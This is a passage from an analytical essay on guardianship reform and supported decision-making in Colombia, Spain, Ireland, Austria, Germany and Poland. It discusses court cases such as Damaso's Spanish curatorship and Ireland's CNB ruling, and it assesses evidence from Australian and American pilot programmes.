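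The defence is weaker for support that a judge has ordered. For example, a court might appoint a supporter to manage the sale of a flat for a woman in a coma, who then wakes up three months later. She can now decide for herself, but until the judge changes or ends the order, the sale can be annulled if she sells the flat alone. She never agreed to this restriction, and she cannot lift it by visiting a notary.

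The law's rules on registered property create a smaller problem. When somebody uses any kind of support to sell a house, the public record must include a note of it. The note lets buyers check that the seller followed Article 19, but it also reveals that the seller needed help.

### What Colombia's Constitutional Court decided

Opponents challenged Law 1996 soon after it passed, arguing in two cases that Congress had used the wrong procedure. Colombia's constitution requires "statutory laws", which Congress must pass by a more demanding process, for certain matters, including the regulation of fundamental rights and the procedures for protecting them. Congress had passed Law 1996 as an ordinary law.

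The court rejected this challenge to the whole law on 4 February 2021, in Ruling C-022, according to notes in an annotated edition of Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1996*. A second claimant argued that most of the law's articles, including those on support agreements, advance directives and the ban on interdiction, had to be passed as a statutory law because they set up the means of protecting a fundamental right. On 29 April, in Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-118-21* (2021), the judges held that their February ruling had already settled the matter.

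These rulings removed the risk that a procedural defect would invalidate the entire reform. They did not settle whether Article 19 respects equal legal capacity, because the objection concerned only the procedure Congress used to pass the law.

### Spain's Law 8/2021

Spain's reform, *Ley 8/2021, de 2 de junio* (BOE, 2021), took effect on 3 September 2021. Its preamble describes legal capacity as inherent in being human, so that no court can modify it. Judges may specify the acts for which somebody needs support, but may no longer declare anyone incapable or simply take away their rights.

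The law provides for four kinds of support:

- **Voluntary measures:** The person appoints supporters in a notarised deed and sets their powers and any safeguards. The notary reports the deed to the civil registry, which restricts access to it. The person can also grant a power of attorney that continues, or begins, when they need support.
- **De facto care (*guarda de hecho*):** A relative or other person already gives adequate help without a court appointment. The law treats this as a form of support in its own right.
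- **Curatorship (*curatela*):** A judge appoints a curator for somebody who needs continuing support. Curators normally assist, and represent the person only in specified acts and exceptional cases.
- **A judicial defender:** A judge or court official appoints somebody for an occasional need, or when the usual supporter has a conflict of interest.

In Spain, a judge may order support measures only if voluntary measures are absent or insufficient and no de facto carer gives enough support. If the person needing support has proposed a curator in a notarised deed, the judge must normally appoint that curator. Spain also bars anyone who provides the person with care or housing under a contract from acting as a supporter, including the manager of the person's care home.

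The rules on de facto care suit families who have managed without paperwork. A daughter who looks after her father can carry out minor transactions with his property without going to court, and can apply for a benefit for him as long as it does not significantly change how he lives. If he needs her to represent him in a larger matter, she can ask a judge to authorise only that act, and the judge must hear from him first.

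Curators with representative powers are much closer to guardians. They may act when nobody can establish what the person wants despite considerable effort. They must then consider the person's life history, beliefs and values, and aim to make the decision the person would have made without needing representation. This test is closer to substituted judgment than to the Committee's "best interpretation" standard. Judges must normally review curatorships within three years, or six in exceptional cases.

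When the law took effect, orders that merely removed rights lapsed immediately, but existing guardians stayed in place under the rules for representative curators. The person under guardianship or the guardian can ask for a review, which the court must complete within a year. If nobody asks, the judge or prosecutor must start one. The law originally allowed three years for these reviews but now allows six, until September 2027. It also lets courts use automated tools to check whether the people concerned have died, which suggests that some of the files are very old.

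### Damaso's flat

Spain's Supreme Court first applied the new law five days after it took effect. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 589/2021, de 8 de septiembre de 2021* (2021) concerned a man in Oviedo whom the published judgment calls Damaso. In 2018 he was 66, lived alone and had no known close relatives. His neighbours told the prosecutor that he took discarded objects and food from street bins and piled them up in his flat. He had not seen a doctor for years. The prosecutor asked a court to determine his capacity and what support he needed.

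Damaso said there was nothing wrong with him and that he wanted no support. When the judge interviewed him, he answered every question precisely and coherently. He said that he took only things in good condition, and that any smell came from food he had recently left out. He had saved money by spending so little, and he mentioned a deposit of €150,000 and several properties.

A forensic doctor diagnosed Damaso with Diogenes syndrome (a pattern of hoarding and severe self-neglect) and a possible personality disorder, and reported that he was unaware of his condition. The trial judge found an evident risk to hygiene in the building, but found that the syndrome had caused no emergency involving actual and immediate danger to Damaso or anyone else.

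In March 2019 the judge modified Damaso's legal capacity and made the regional government of Asturias his guardian solely so that its staff could enter his flat to clean and tidy it as often as the government thought fit. An appeal court upheld this in June, noting that the smell reached the landing and the building's entrance. Damaso's lawyers appealed again, arguing that "manias or eccentricities" did not justify making him admit strangers to his home, at his own expense and against his will.

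The Supreme Court postponed its decision to let the parties comment on the new law. Damaso repeated that nobody should impose any support on him, though he accepted that the city might act under its own social powers. The prosecutor now proposed a curator instead of a guardian. Damaso would help choose the cleaning service and decide when it came, and the curator would overrule him only if he refused to cooperate. The prosecutor also wanted the curator to arrange treatment and the court to review the measure every six months.

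The judges cancelled the declaration that modified Damaso's capacity because the new law no longer allowed such declarations. But they confirmed the cleaning and care, replaced the guardianship with a curatorship, and adopted some of the prosecutor's proposals. The curator was to seek Damaso's cooperation but could ensure the services were provided if he refused.

### "Social cruelty"

The judges recognised that the hardest question was whether a court could order support for a man who had clearly refused it. Under the new law, an application for support normally goes through a simplified procedure. If the person objects, that procedure ends, but the applicant can then bring a contested case. The judges' first argument was that this second stage would make no sense if the person's objection always prevailed.

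This argument does not establish the court's conclusion, because a contested hearing could still be useful even if the person's objection were decisive. For example, the hearing could be used to find out whether the objection was really theirs or came from a relative who was pressuring them.

The judges next relied on the wording of the Civil Code, which requires courts to *atender* to the person's will, wishes and preferences "in all cases". The Spanish verb can mean either to satisfy a wish or to take it into account, and the judges chose the second meaning. The text allows that reading, but like the European Court's standard in *A.-M.V.*, it falls short of the "respect" in Article 12(4).

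Finally, the judges argued that Damaso's disorder kept him from seeing how far his condition had declined. They said that leaving him alone on the pretext of respecting his will would be "social cruelty". This is their most persuasive argument, because Damaso had nobody else. His neighbours, some of them once friends, now avoided him, and he was neglecting his food and hygiene. The measure was also narrow, since it put nobody in charge of his savings or properties and required the curator to try persuasion first.

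The argument still depends heavily on Damaso's diagnosis. He could explain what he was doing and why, and the courts found his cognitive faculties largely unaffected. But they treated his denial that he was ill as a sign of the illness, which left him with almost no way to show that his refusal was a real decision. Another elderly man with €150,000 in the bank and a filthy flat, but no diagnosis, might face a complaint from his neighbours or a cleaning order from the city, but he would be less likely to get a curator. Because the trial judge found no immediate danger, the measure would probably also fail the emergency rule that Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake proposed.

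Other critics think the law itself protects people like Damaso too little. Langelaan Osset (2023), a Spanish lawyer, uses court cases about Diogenes syndrome, bipolar disorder and paranoid schizophrenia to question how well the new system serves people with extreme disorders. On this view, the Supreme Court had to find arguments to avoid the effect of a statute that gives too much weight to what a seriously ill person says.

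Under the Committee's corrected definition, Damaso's curatorship is substitute decision-making because a court imposed it against his will. Peru and Colombia also let judges choose supporters for some people who have not asked for them, so neither country's law fully ends substitute decision-making as the Committee defines it. Both laws limit this mainly to people who cannot express their wishes. The UN Deputy High Commissioner called the three reforms "first steps", which therefore seems accurate.

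Under Colombia's law, Damaso's neighbours could not have obtained the same order, because he could express his wishes. They would have had to rely on housing or public health rules that apply to everybody. Those rules might have got the flat cleaned, but they would not have required anyone to check whether he was eating.

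## Ireland, Austria, Germany and Poland: support alongside court-appointed representatives

Irish judges can still declare that an adult lacks capacity, which judges in Peru, Colombia and Spain no longer can. Under the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in full operation since April 2023, judges must limit this finding to particular decisions and consider whether the person could make them with help. If the person could not, a court can appoint a representative. The UN Committee rejects systems that keep substitute decision-making alongside support, so the Act would not satisfy it. Ireland is still a good test of the more modest hope that courts will rarely need to appoint representatives if the law offers people help first, though its courts have appointed a great many so far.

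### Three kinds of helper

The Irish Act's functional test has almost the same four parts as the one in the English Mental Capacity Act. Unlike the English test, it does not require that an impairment of the mind or brain cause the person's inability to decide, a requirement that even some defenders of functional tests regard as direct discrimination. It is still open to the objection that disabled people are much more likely to be tested.

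The Act creates three tiers of help. Suppose Irene, the widow with a house to sell, lives in Cork and wants her son Paul to help her.

On the lowest tier, she signs an agreement making him her decision-making assistant. His role is much the same as under an American support agreement, and she still makes the decision and signs the contract herself.

On the middle tier, Paul becomes Irene's co-decision-maker, and they jointly make the decisions listed in their agreement. He must follow her wishes unless he can reasonably foresee serious harm to her or someone else. This gives Irene more freedom than she would have in Saskatchewan, where a co-decision-maker can object if a decision is likely to cause a loss to her property. If she wants to sell to the neighbour's daughter for much less than the house is worth, Paul would have to show that the low price would seriously harm her, and his smaller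 inheritance would not count.

At the third tier, a court appoints a decision-making representative if Irene cannot make the decision even with a co-decision-maker. The representative can then sell the house on her behalf. The Circuit Court hears most of these cases, while the High Court deals with people leaving the old guardianship system.

The Act's principles bind the courts on every tier. A court must interfere as little as possible and encourage the person to take part. It must also give effect, as far as practicable, to the person's "past and present will and preferences". The Act gives priority to neither past nor present wishes, so it would not make the case of Joan and her bacon any easier for an Irish judge.

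A new public body, the Decision Support Service, registers and supervises these arrangements. It also keeps a panel of professionals whom judges can appoint as representatives when no relative or friend is suitable.

### The end of wardship

The Act also abolishes wardship for adults, which rested on the Lunacy Regulation (Ireland) Act of 1871. The High Court took charge of people it found to be "of unsound mind" and unable to manage their affairs. It treated them as lacking capacity in every area of life and made decisions for them based on their best interests. Each ward had a "committee", an old legal term for the person who acted for them. The committee was often a parent or other relative, and otherwise usually an official called the General Solicitor.

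Every adult ward was supposed to leave wardship by 26 April 2026, three years after the Act came into operation. The National Disability Authority's *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2025, the courts had discharged 250 people and 1,602 adults were still wards. In the Act's first 31 months, 210 wards died. Another 166 people entered wardship because the Act let applications made before the start date continue.

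The official starting figure of 2,173 wards also included 277 people who had already died when the Act came into operation. Nobody had yet taken them off the list, which suggests that wards were not closely monitored.

At the average rate of those 31 months, discharging everyone who remained would take more than 16 years, but the courts were speeding up. The Authority's percentages imply that judges had discharged about 160 to 180 people by the end of August 2025, and therefore another 70 to 90 in the next three months.

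Parliament changed the law shortly before the April deadline was missed. An amending Act of 31 March 2026 keeps the deadline but lets the High Court extend it in individual cases, as Mondaq's *Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) explains. A second extension requires exceptional circumstances, and every ward must have a ruling on their capacity by 25 October 2027. The High Court sat through its Easter vacation to hear cases. To discharge 1,602 people in the 23 months to October 2027, judges would need to handle about 70 cases a month, more than twice the rate of autumn 2025.

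The delay is partly because many families do not want wardship to end. Relatives told the Authority's researchers that they valued the wardship office's staff, the court's help in obtaining services and, above all, its management of the ward's money. Some thought the Decision Support Service would take over the wardship office's work, which was never the plan under the Act.

The Irish Times' *Mother distressed that new law requires disabled son's discharge from wardship* (2026) describes a family with good reason to worry. The son is a young man who was injured at birth and needs two carers at all times. His parents look after him at home and had acted for him in wardship for about six years. He had received interim payments from a claim over his injuries, with more to come. Judge Mark Heslin discharged him from wardship and appointed his mother to represent him in welfare and financial matters,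 with a review of his capacity after three years. She took the role alone to spare her husband, who was trying to work full-time. She now also has to manage the payments and plans to hire an accountant.

The son seems to have gained little. Nobody disputed that he could not make these decisions, and the same people care for him as before. A supporter of the reform could point out that his mother now has to follow his will and preferences as far as anyone can discover them, and that a judge will review his case again in three years. But his mother has to do the extra work, and a better reform would have given her somewhere to get help with investments.

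### Twenty-six minutes in the High Court

The National Disability Authority's researchers watched 66 discharge hearings, in person or by video, which lasted 26 minutes on average. The ward attended 40 of them, 30 by video link. Judges often simplified their language and explained the options. They routinely offered the ward a chance to speak, but few conversations followed. Lawyers mostly presented written evidence. A solicitor had usually visited the ward at least twice beforehand and recorded what they wanted, so a short hearing does not prove that nobody had listened to them.

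At a discharge hearing, a judge has three findings to choose from. The person may have capacity, may lack it unless they have a co-decision-maker, or may lack it even with one. These are the results for the 250 people discharged by November 2025, and for the 59 whose discharge the researchers watched (the other seven hearings ended in adjournments):

| Arrangement after wardship | All discharges | Discharges the researchers watched |
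|---|---|---|
| No formal support | 33 (13%) | 7 (12%) |
| Co-decision-maker | 22 (9%) | 3 (5%) |
| Representative | 195 (78%) | 49 (83%) |

The first row is the strongest evidence against wardship. The High Court had treated 33 people as unable to decide anything, but judges who examined their decision-making found that none needed formal support. Some may have recovered since a court made them wards. The early discharges may also have included unusually many people who wanted to leave and could press for it, so we cannot assume that 13 per cent of the remaining 1,602 would get the same result.

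The researchers also met 27 people who were wards or had recently been discharged, and the relatives and others who acted for them. Eleven of the 27 could not contribute to the interview. Several of the others described wardship as demeaning and said that, unlike their friends, they had never had the chance to make their own decisions and learn from them. A minority said it had made little difference to their daily lives, and some had controlled their everyday spending throughout. Many did not know that wardship was ending or what would come next.

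Only five of the participants had completed the discharge process, too few to show how discharge usually turns out. They talked about "freedom" and living more independently, but also about fearing the responsibility. That fear is understandable in someone a court has kept from making decisions for years, and it suggests that people need practice and support as well as a court order.

Discharge also does not guarantee that a person is free to leave the place where they live. The Act gives the High Court no power to make new detention orders for wards, and the government had not brought in separate legislation on deprivation of liberty. The court has therefore used its inherent jurisdiction (powers that do not depend on a statute) to detain people who lack capacity, including some who are in or leaving wardship. One professional the researchers interviewed called the rise in applications to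 detain people this way a "monumental" problem.

### Why representatives outnumber supporters

Nationally, use of the three tiers is just as lopsided. The Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report* reports more than 7,000 registered arrangements, including more than 5,000 enduring powers of attorney, which people make in advance in case they lose capacity, and over 2,000 representation orders. A more detailed count from 2026 lists 2,014 representation orders, 202 agreements with decision-making assistants and 185 with co-decision-makers, so representatives account for about 84 per cent of arrangements in the three tiers.

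Judges had appointed 195 representatives for former wards by November 2025. Unless discharges from wardship rose enormously in 2026, most of the 2,014 orders concern people who were never wards.

Some people, such as the young man with two carers, need a representative because they could not take part in the decision however well it was explained. However, 11 of the 27 people in the Authority's group could not contribute to an interview, and representatives make up a much larger share of the national figures than that. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but severe disability seems unlikely to fully explain the high share of representatives.

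Another reason is that many people have nobody to act as co-decision-maker. In the hearings the researchers watched, eight people could have decided with a co-decision-maker, but only three got one. The other five got a representative, the tier above, because no suitable person was willing or able to be their co-decision-maker. Decisis' *Gentleman with intellectual disability discharged from wardship appointed decision making representative* describes a man to whom this happened. The court told his representative to make decisions jointly with him as far as possible, as a co-decision-maker would.

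The state keeps a panel of representatives but no panel of co-decision-makers, and several professionals told the researchers that this was a problem. The gap is partly deliberate, because the Act requires a co-decision-maker to be a relative or friend with whom the person already has a relationship of trust, and a stranger from a panel would not qualify. This is understandable, since a co-decision-maker has to know the person well. But it leaves an isolated person with only a representative from the panel, who is also a stranger and has more power than a co-decision-maker. It would be better to let the person spend some months getting to know a volunteer and then decide whether to appoint them.

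Hospitals and banks probably also skew the figures toward court appointments. A hospital that wants to move a patient into a nursing home needs someone to agree, and applying to court reliably gets an answer. Nobody has a comparable reason to arrange an assistance agreement. Families may also see little point in signing one, because a daughter can explain a bank letter to her father without it. The figure of 202 therefore greatly understates how many people in Ireland get help with decisions, though it may fairly reflect how few of them find the lowest tier useful.

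Judges do not always choose a relative, even when one volunteers. In the hearings the researchers watched, judges appointed 49 representatives, of whom 35 were professionals from the panel and 14 were family members. Irish Legal News' *Another milestone for assisted decision-making in Ireland* describes a case in which a woman's siblings agreed that she lacked capacity to decide about her care, home, treatment and money. They thought the family should represent her, while the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health system, wanted someone from the panel. In Gazette.ie's *Ruling 'milestone' on decision-making*, the judge who passed over a woman's siblings said the family could not be objective about such decisions.

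Objectivity is a strange qualification for the job because it suits someone applying the best-interests standard, which the Act was supposed to replace. A brother who has known the woman all her life may be better placed to find out what she wants than a professional who met her last month, unless he stands to gain from the decision or has stopped listening to her.

Other relatives are relieved to hand over the job. The Irish Times' *Man with brain injury from assault discharged from High Court wardship* (2024) reports that the man had been a ward for 15 years. His wife gave him a great deal of support, and the judge praised her, but she did not want to make his financial decisions.

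The independent review that the government welcomed in its announcement found the Decision Support Service's director effective and "a major driver" of the Act's implementation. The Mental Health Commission, which the service is part of, commissioned the review. It assessed how well the office does its job, so its favourable finding does not rule out that courts are appointing representatives for people who could have managed with less. A statutory review of the whole Act is due by April 2028, within five years of its commencement.

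### Who speaks for Ava?

The Irish Supreme Court first considered the Act in *In the Matter of CNB*, decided in October 2026. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* sets out the history of the woman at the centre of the case, whom the court called Ava. She was born in 1996 and has schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. She was in a psychiatric unit in Galway from 2017 until May 2022, when she moved to a residential centre in County Meath, on the other side of the country. Her mother, who lived in Galway, objected to the distance. In October 2022 the High Court made Ava a ward, despite opposition from her mother and half-sister, and the General Solicitor became her committee.

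In January 2026 a solicitor known as Mr A applied for Ava's discharge. He had a legal aid certificate in her name but took his instructions only from the General Solicitor. He asked the court to appoint a representative from the panel. Ava's half-sister, a qualified social worker, wanted to represent her in personal welfare decisions. She argued that the General Solicitor was not conveying what Ava wanted, and that Ava needed her own lawyer.

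Accounts differ on whom Ava wanted as her representative, though both name a relative rather than a stranger. According to Irish Legal News, the half-sister's complaint was that Ava wanted her father to be her representative. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal potentially significant to wards of court* (2026) reports that the half-sister told the High Court that Ava had agreed to her taking the role. Both could be true if Ava was happy with either of them or had changed her mind.

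Judge David Nolan refused separate representation in the High Court. He said that the General Solicitor and Mr A were acting in Ava's best interests. He then appointed somebody from the panel to make decisions about her welfare, property and affairs. According to the Supreme Court of Ireland's *CNB a Ward Of Court -v- The General Solicitors* (2026), the half-sister obtained permission on 25 June to appeal directly to the Supreme Court.

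Her appeal had two grounds, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) quotes from the leading judgment by Ms Justice Hyland. The first was that nobody independent had represented Ava, and the second was that the order was too broad. It gave the representative power over all personal welfare and property decisions without specifying any particular ones. The judge also had not considered whether Ava might need different representatives for different matters, or distinguished enough between the kinds of decision when assessing her capacity.

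Hyland rejected the demand for a separate lawyer for three reasons. A separate lawyer would be inappropriate, because a ward and her committee are not separate parties and the committee has no interests of its own in the case. It was also impossible, because the law treats a ward as lacking capacity in all areas, including the capacity to instruct a solicitor. And it was unnecessary, because the committee must act in Ava's interests, which require the court to have everything it needs to apply the Act's principles. In particular, the committee must ensure, as far as possible, that somebody finds out what Ava wants and tells the judge.

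The half-sister still won a new hearing of the application, because the Supreme Court held that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles in appointing the representative. Hyland attributed the problems to a failure to carry out the Act's duties and saw no "inherent defect in the representational model itself". Mr Justice Hogan agreed in a concurring judgment.

The argument that separate representation was impossible follows from the law of wardship, but it is uncomfortable. The hearing was meant to establish what Ava could decide, yet until it ended she could not choose who would represent her, because the law treated her as unable to decide anything. Even under Florida's guardianship procedure, an adult who faces a finding of incapacity gets a lawyer and may choose a different one. A middle course would have been to give Ava a lawyer solely to find out and present her wishes. That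 would not have required her to be able to run a lawsuit.

It is also doubtful that having no separate interests is enough. The General Solicitor had nothing to gain from a panel appointment, but she could still disagree with Ava about who the representative should be. Even a scrupulous solicitor who takes instructions from one side of a disagreement will find it difficult to present the other side well. The ruling addresses this by making the committee responsible for putting Ava's wishes before the court. Whether that works will depend on how judges respond when a committee reports the ward's wishes briefly and then argues against them at length.

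The breadth of such orders affects many people besides Ava. The Act's principle of minimal intervention seems to require a judge to specify, for example, that a representative may decide where Ava lives but not which relatives she visits. Professionals told the National Disability Authority that broad orders left representatives unsure of the limits of their role. The High Court had already faced the question in December 2025, in *HSE v VV*, which Casemine describes as a case about how broad an appointment must or may be when a person lacks capacity across several areas of life. Broad orders are practical because returning to court for every new decision is slow and expensive. But a family with a broad order against them has the same complaint as a family under plenary guardianship, that the court took away decisions nobody had examined.

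### Austria and Germany

Austria's Protection of Adults Act, in force since July 2018, offers four kinds of representation. A person can grant a power of attorney in advance. If they can no longer do that but understand the idea of representation in outline, they can still choose a representative, a little like an adult making an agreement in British Columbia. Close relatives can register as representatives for certain matters, and a court can appoint somebody as a last resort. The last two arrangements expire after three years unless someone renews them, whereas under older guardianship laws the person had to act to end the arrangement. An appointment leaves the person's legal capacity formally intact, though a judge can require the court-appointed representative's approval for particular acts to prevent serious danger to the person. In 2023 the UN Committee complained about the high number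 of people with representatives. This suggests that even a well-designed set of options may steer people towards representation, because none of them provides a supporter who only helps.

Germany abolished guardianship for adults in 1992 and replaced it with *Betreuung*, under which a court appoints a legal carer (a *Betreuer*) for matters in which a person needs one. A reform in force since January 2023 gave the person's wishes more weight. Under section 1821 of the Civil Code, the carer must find out what the person wants, help them achieve it, and use the power to represent them only where necessary. The carer may depart from a wish if following it would considerably endanger the person or their property, and the person cannot recognise the danger or act on that knowledge because of illness or disability. A *Betreuer* could therefore have stopped Daniel, the bus driver, from sending away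 his savings while he was manic. The carer may also refuse a wish that they could not reasonably be expected to carry out. The law forbids courts to appoint a carer against a person's "free will", but this might not have protected Damaso, the hoarder in Oviedo. A German judge could hold that his disorder had made his refusal unfree, which is close to what the Spanish court said.

### Poland's bill

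Polish courts can still take away an adult's legal capacity completely. The Civil Code allows total incapacitation (*ubezwłasnowolnienie*) if illness, intellectual disability or another mental disorder, including addiction, prevents someone from controlling their conduct. The person's contracts are then void, apart from small everyday purchases, and a guardian acts for them. Partial incapacitation is for people who need help with their affairs but whose condition does not justify total incapacitation. They keep some powers but need a curator's consent for most commitments. Poland protected this practice with a declaration when it ratified the Convention.

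Applications for incapacitation in Poland rose from 12,983 in 2012, the year the country ratified the Convention, to 18,283 in 2024, an increase of about 41 per cent. These figures count applications, not orders, so they do not show how many people lost their legal capacity. An ageing population may account for much of the rise, since families often need authority over the affairs of a parent with dementia. But ratifying a treaty seems to change little if a bank or care home still asks relatives for a court order.

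A government bill to abolish incapacitation had its first reading in parliament in June 2026. It would replace the present guardian and curator with four roles. Critics say that this renames guardianship. Whether they are right depends on the powers the representatives would have. Suppose a court gives a 75-year-old man with dementia a representative he did not ask for. If he needs the representative's signature to sell his car, and the representative can overrule him whenever a sale looks unwise, he still has a guardian. He would be better off than under the present law if he could sell the car himself and the representative had to follow his wishes except where they would put him in serious danger, though the UN Committee would object to the appointment.

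After a first reading, a Polish bill still needs work in committee, two more readings, consideration by the Senate and the president's signature. Until then, courts can still order incapacitation. Poland's constitution denies the vote to anyone a court has incapacitated, so abolishing incapacitation would prevent anyone else from losing the vote in this way, regardless of how the four roles work in practice.

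## What trials and pilot programmes show

Governments have rewritten their guardianship laws with little research on how well support works. The American legal scholars Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell made this criticism in 2013, in an article asking whether supported decision-making was a viable alternative to guardianship. They thought support might give disabled people more control over their lives. But so little was known about how it works in practice that they could not rule out the opposite effect, since a supporter may make a choice while appearing only to explain it.

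Pilot programmes in Australia and the United States have shown that many disabled people can choose supporters and make decisions with their help. It is much less clear whether those people are better off than they would have been with a guardian.

### Twenty-six agreements in South Australia

Australia's first trial of supported decision-making took place in South Australia between 2010 and 2012. The state's public advocate, who can act as guardian for adults with nobody else suitable, ran it with money from a charitable fund. The trial was for people whose decision-making was affected by a brain injury, a stroke, an intellectual disability or a neurological condition, according to the South Australian Office of the Public Advocate's *History of Supported Decision-Making Projects at the Office of the Public Advocate* (2024). Each person nominated one or more supporters, and a separate monitor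 helped with the process and looked out for problems.

The South Australian Office of the Public Advocate (2019) reports that the trial helped 26 people set up agreements. This showed that people with these disabilities could choose a supporter and put the arrangement in writing. But the number of agreements does not show whether anyone made different decisions afterwards, or whether any of the 26 would otherwise have had a guardian.

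Other Australian states soon ran their own pilots. *Delivering decision making support to people with cognitive disability* (Bigby, Douglas and colleagues, 2017) reviewed those that ran between 2010 and 2015. All were small and similar in design, pairing one disabled person with one supporter. Most of the disabled people had a mild intellectual disability. The evaluations reported good outcomes, and supporters valued the help from programme staff. But the programmes had trouble finding supporters, and many of the disabled people had little experience of making decisions and were used to others expecting little of them.

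It was also unclear where support with decisions ended and other kinds of help began. For example, a supporter who helps a man choose a flat might also drive him to see it, argue with the landlord about the deposit and remind him to pay the rent. If his life improves, an evaluator can't easily tell whether help with the decision was the cause.

The pilots showed that providing support was feasible, but Bigby and colleagues judged that the evaluations lacked the depth and rigour needed for firm conclusions about costs or outcomes. The Queensland Office of the Public Advocate's *A journey towards autonomy?* had already pointed out that no Australian trial had included a large or varied group of people.

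Some funders of pilots also wanted a particular result. South Australia's Health and Community Services Complaints Commissioner funded a later project for two years "with the intention of demonstrating the project's many benefits", according to the commissioner's *The Health and Community Services Complaints Commissioner's Supported Decision Making Project*. The commissioner hoped that two independent evaluations would help the project continue, but it ended in August 2015. Independent evaluators can still report poor results, but funders who want to know whether a programme works should be equally open to evidence that it doesn't.

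### "Do you think you make good decisions?"

New South Wales ran its first pilot from 2012 to 2014. WestWood Spice's *Supported Decision Making Pilot evaluation* (2015) includes charts on participants' everyday, medical, financial and "big" decisions, and on their answers to "Do you think you make good decisions?"

Participants' answers about their own decision-making are useful as a measure of confidence, which people who have never been allowed to decide anything may need before they try. But a confident person may still decide badly. A man who says after six months that he now makes good decisions may have learned to compare phone contracts, or he may have spent that time with people who praised whatever he chose.

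The state's second project, on financial decisions, was due to run for 12 months from January 2016, according to UNSW's *SDM2 Evaluation Plan* (2021). SPRC's *Evaluation of the Supported Decision Making Phase 2 (SDM2) project* describes how the NSW Trustee and Guardian and other government agencies ran a support programme and trained supporters and service providers. Financial decisions should be easier to assess than most, because unpaid bills, new debts and unexplained withdrawals all leave records. Bank statements would be better evidence of how well a person is managing than the person's own account.

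Australian researchers have also designed stronger studies. *Supported decision-making in Australia* reports that evaluations are few and mostly lack rigour, but it describes one with a control group that tests training materials for supporters. The Queensland Government's *Effective decision making support* sets out a plan to interview supporters and the people they support before a training programme, straight after it, and three, six and twelve months later. Repeated interviews are valuable because supporters may return to old habits in the months after training, such as a mother answering for her son.

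Comparing trained supporters with an untrained control group can show whether the training changed how supporters behave, but not whether the people they support are better off than they would be with a guardian.

### Massachusetts, New York and other American pilots

The American pilots generally taught disabled people and their supporters about supported decision-making, helped them set up an arrangement and then interviewed them about it. *Supported Decision Making in Minnesota*, an interim report from the Minnesota Department of Human Services (January 2025), reviews several of these pilots, and the interviews were positive overall.

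Elizabeth Pell and Virginia Mulkern evaluated the Massachusetts pilot, where participants said they had become more confident and better at making decisions. Their supporters often noticed the same changes and thought the person could manage without a guardian, even if they currently had one. Participants in northern Virginia reported more independence and control over their lives. Participants in New York's pilot also reported more confidence, and some were trying to end their guardianships.

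Positive interviews are weak evidence that supported decision-making caused the improvement. In New York, setting up an agreement took 9 to 12 meetings with a facilitator. A young man who spends an hour a month talking with a friendly volunteer about what he wants from life may grow in confidence even if he never uses his supporters. To separate the effect of the meetings from the effect of the support, researchers could give another group the same number of meetings about something else, such as cooking.

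Some programmes also struggled to recruit and keep participants, and dropout can bias results. If a woman stops coming after falling out with her supporter, she may miss the final interview. The people who remain will then give a more favourable picture of support than the full group would have.

Every pilot in the Minnesota review found that support was a viable alternative to guardianship, and in several of them participants had their guardianship removed. The removals are strong evidence that those participants no longer needed a guardian, because a court agreed. They also show that some people stay under guardianship until somebody helps them leave it.

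The pilots provide less evidence about preventing guardianship in the first place. Lawyers in New York and Georgia began to refer clients to the projects or ask project staff for advice, but according to the review, this evidence is anecdotal and it is unclear how many people the pilots diverted. Counting them requires knowing who would otherwise have gone to court. A mother who signs a support agreement with her daughter may have been about to apply for guardianship, or she may never have considered it.

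### Minnesota's 71 people

Minnesota gave grants to five organisations in 2024 to promote supported decision-making and help people avoid or leave guardianship. The Minnesota Department of Human Services published its final report, under the same title as the interim one, in December 2025. It covers the first 15 months of work, up to September 2025:

- The organisations worked directly with 567 people and gave 281 of them active help in becoming more independent.
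- They enrolled 81 people in programmes to set up formal support or to reduce or end an overly restrictive guardianship.
- They helped 71 people to use a less restrictive alternative to guardianship, regain some rights under an existing guardianship, or end it.

Not all of the 71 people in the last figure replaced a guardian with a supporter. One woman regained her right to vote, which a court order had removed without giving a reason, but she still had a guardian who could make other decisions for her. A staff member went with her to vote in November 2024, and the organisation that helped her reported that this was deeply meaningful to her.

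Another woman was struggling to look after herself and her husband, who had advanced dementia. A hospital had already put him under emergency guardianship, and she was at risk of the same. One of the organisations helped her find supported housing for them both. She went to the emergency room less often, and named two people who could make health care decisions for her if necessary. She kept her legal rights, but the housing seems to be much of the reason. Also, a health care agent, when needed, decides for the person, which is not what the Committee means by support.

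The 71 are about one in eight of the 567, but this isn't a success rate, because many of the others were still working with the organisations when the count ended, and some were never under guardianship or close to it. The programmes also had different aims, which made their results hard to combine.

The department acknowledges that the study, as designed, cannot measure its impact on participants and does not cover their wellbeing or satisfaction. Its interim report defined success as setting up a support arrangement and restoring or keeping the person's rights. By that measure, a man who moves from guardianship to a support arrangement counts as a success even if he loses his savings to a flatmate a month later.

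Counting restored rights as a measure of success can be defended on principle. If legal capacity is a right that every adult has, regaining it is a good result whatever the person then does with it. We do not judge the right to vote by whether people vote wisely. But defenders of guardianship say it protects people from harm, and counting restored rights does not test that claim.

### People who have somebody to ask

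If a study found that people with support agreements are exploited less often than people under guardianship, that would not by itself show that support is safer. People with support agreements have usually found at least one person willing to help them, while many people under guardianship have nobody, and this could explain the difference.

To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose that 5 per cent of disabled adults with a reliable relative are exploited each year, compared with 20 per cent of those without one, and that having a supporter or a guardian makes no difference to the risk.

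| Arrangement | People with a reliable relative | People without one | Expected number exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agreement | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Guardianship | 20 | 80 | 17 |

Neither arrangement has any effect, but guardianship looks more than three times as dangerous as supported decision-making, only because the two groups differ in how many people had a relative to rely on.

Pilots have been selective about who takes part. Many of New York's early participants were young adults living with their parents. The Australian pilots mainly involved people with mild intellectual disabilities, who may find it easier to understand a decision and to complain about a bad supporter. Staff may also choose people they expect to do well. Two of Minnesota's organisations looked among their own guardianship clients for people who might manage with less restrictive arrangements. That is sensible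 if the aim is to end unnecessary guardianships, but the results cannot be applied to the clients they passed over.

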